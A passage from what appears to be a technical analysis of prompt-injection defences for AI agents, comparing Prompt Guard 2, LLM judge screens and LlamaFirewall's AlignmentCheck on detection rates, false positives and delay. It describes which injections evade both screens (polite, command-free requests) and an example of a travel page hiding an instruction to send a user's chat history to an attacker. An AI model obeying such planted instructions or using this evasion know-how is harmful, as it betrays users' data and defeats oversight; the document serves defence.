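If they catch entirely different attacks, they stop 502 and miss 498. If every attack the judge catches is one the classifier also catches, they stop only 307 and miss 693. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

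0.693 × 0.805 = 0.558

so together they miss between 49.8% and 69.3% of the attacks, and 55.8% under independence.

The same reasoning applies to false positives. The classifier flagged 14.5% of harmless documents and the judge 0.1%, so together they flag between 14.5% and 14.6%. Adding the judge to the classifier therefore produces almost no extra false positives, but adding the classifier to the judge raises the rate from 0.1% to at least 14.5%.

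The true miss rate is probably above 55.8%, because some attacks are hard for both screens to detect. For example, a polite request to change the form of an answer contains no command to ignore earlier instructions and no harmful content, so Prompt Guard 2 has little to detect. A judge model that isn't given the user's task may also classify the injected request as harmless.

In an invented example of this effect, half of the attacks are blunt and half are polite. The classifier misses 40% of the blunt attacks and 98.6% of the polite ones, while the judge misses 62% and 99%. Their overall miss rates are still 69.3% and 80.5%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, the pair misses 24.8% of the blunt attacks and 97.6% of the polite ones, an average of 61.2%. Most of the attacks the judge catches are blunt ones, which the classifier often catches too.

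The contest results show this kind of overlap. In the replay of 25,323 attacks from the first phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the classifier caught 60.4%, the judge 99.4% and the two together 99.6%. The judge therefore missed about 150 attacks, and the classifier caught about 50 of those, or a third. If their misses were independent, it would have caught about 90. Because the published rates are rounded, the classifier's share of the judge's misses could be anywhere from about a fifth to just under a half, which is still below the 60.4% it caught overall.

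A pair of screens with different weaknesses would do better. On BIPIA, Liu found that Sheltron, one of the newer classifiers, caught 87% of the injections that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, while his Qwen judge caught 1%. On code that attacks other systems when someone runs it, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge 61%. Running both would cover each of these gaps. It would help much less with requests to perform an unrelated but harmless task, because neither screen caught more than 20% of those, so the pair could catch at most 40%.

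The allowance for false positives also has to cover both screens, because two screens that each flag 1% of harmless texts can together flag up to 2%. At 1% false positives, Prompt Guard 2 caught 4% of Biswas's task-overriding injections, so a parallel pair would catch at most 23.5%, four percentage points more than the judge alone. For attacks of this type, a developer can get the higher figure of 50.2% only by accepting an alarm on one harmless document in seven.

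### Delay over twenty tool outputs

Suppose an agent reads twenty tool outputs one after another, and each fits in a single 512-token window. At Meta's figure of 92.4 milliseconds per window, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model adds 1.8 seconds to the task. The smaller one adds 0.4 seconds.

The judges that Le and colleagues measured took 1.44 to 5.88 seconds per message, or 29 to 118 seconds over the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which the Singapore agency uses, took 1.52 seconds per message and would add 30.4 seconds to the task.

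The ratio between these delays is only approximate because the hardware differs. Meta used an A100, a data-centre processor, while Le and colleagues called most of their judges over the internet, so those delays include network time. They also ran Prompt Guard on an Apple M2 chip, where it took 0.04 seconds per message. That is faster than Meta's figure, presumably because the chat messages were much shorter than 512 tokens.

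In the parallel arrangement, both screens can start at once, so together they take about as long as the judge alone. If the classifier flags a text first, the application doesn't have to wait for the judge. In the cascade with a lower limit of 0.004, the judge would read about 2.9 of twenty harmless documents, and the total delay would be at most 6.3 seconds.

The next table combines these delays with Biswas's results on task-overriding injections. His judge was Qwen2.5-7B, so the judge's detection rates and delays come from different models.

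| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged | Delay over 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M alone | 30.7% | 14.5% | 1.8 s |
| Judge alone | 19.5% | 0.1% | 30.4 s |
| Parallel, either may flag | 30.7% to 50.2% | 14.5% to 14.6% | 30.4 s |
| Cascade with lower limit of 0.004 | at most 30.7% | at most 14.5% | at most 6.3 s |

A thirty-second delay would annoy someone waiting for an answer, but may not matter for an agent that works through a mailbox overnight. The cascade is much faster than the parallel arrangement, but on these attacks it cannot catch more than the classifier alone.

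### LlamaFirewall's pairing

The parallel arrangement and the cascade both give the two models the same text, whereas LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of defences for agents, gives them different text. Prompt Guard 2 checks incoming text, while the action-checking model mentioned earlier, which Meta calls AlignmentCheck, checks the agent's reasoning and planned actions. So although AlignmentCheck is a judge model, it is not an input screen.

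Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate the pairing with an agent that plans a beach holiday. The agent opens a travel site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history elsewhere. Prompt Guard scans the page first, and if it flags the text, the application keeps the page out of the agent's context. If Prompt Guard misses the instruction, the agent may start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck should then flag this as unrelated to planning a holiday and stop the agent before it contacts the attacker's site.

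This design could reduce the number of injections that both screens miss. Polite wording may get an injection past the classifier, but to succeed, the injection still has to change what the agent does, and AlignmentCheck checks for that change. If the agent ignores the injection, AlignmentCheck should let the task continue. AlignmentCheck also runs whatever score Prompt Guard gave the page, even when the classifier confidently misses an injection.

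AlignmentCheck acts late, when the agent may already be following the attacker. It has to detect this before the next harmful action, and like other judges it would have difficulty with an action that fits the user's request, such as paying a false invoice. The agent's reasoning may also repeat the attacker's words, which exposes AlignmentCheck to injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues still call it experimental.

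The LlamaFirewall paper describes its system as a final layer of defence, whereas Anthropic gives that role to hard limits on what the agent can reach. The two approaches are compatible. If both Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck missed the injected instruction on the travel site, a rule that let the agent contact only approved booking services would still block the data transfer, unless the attacker could receive data through one of those services.
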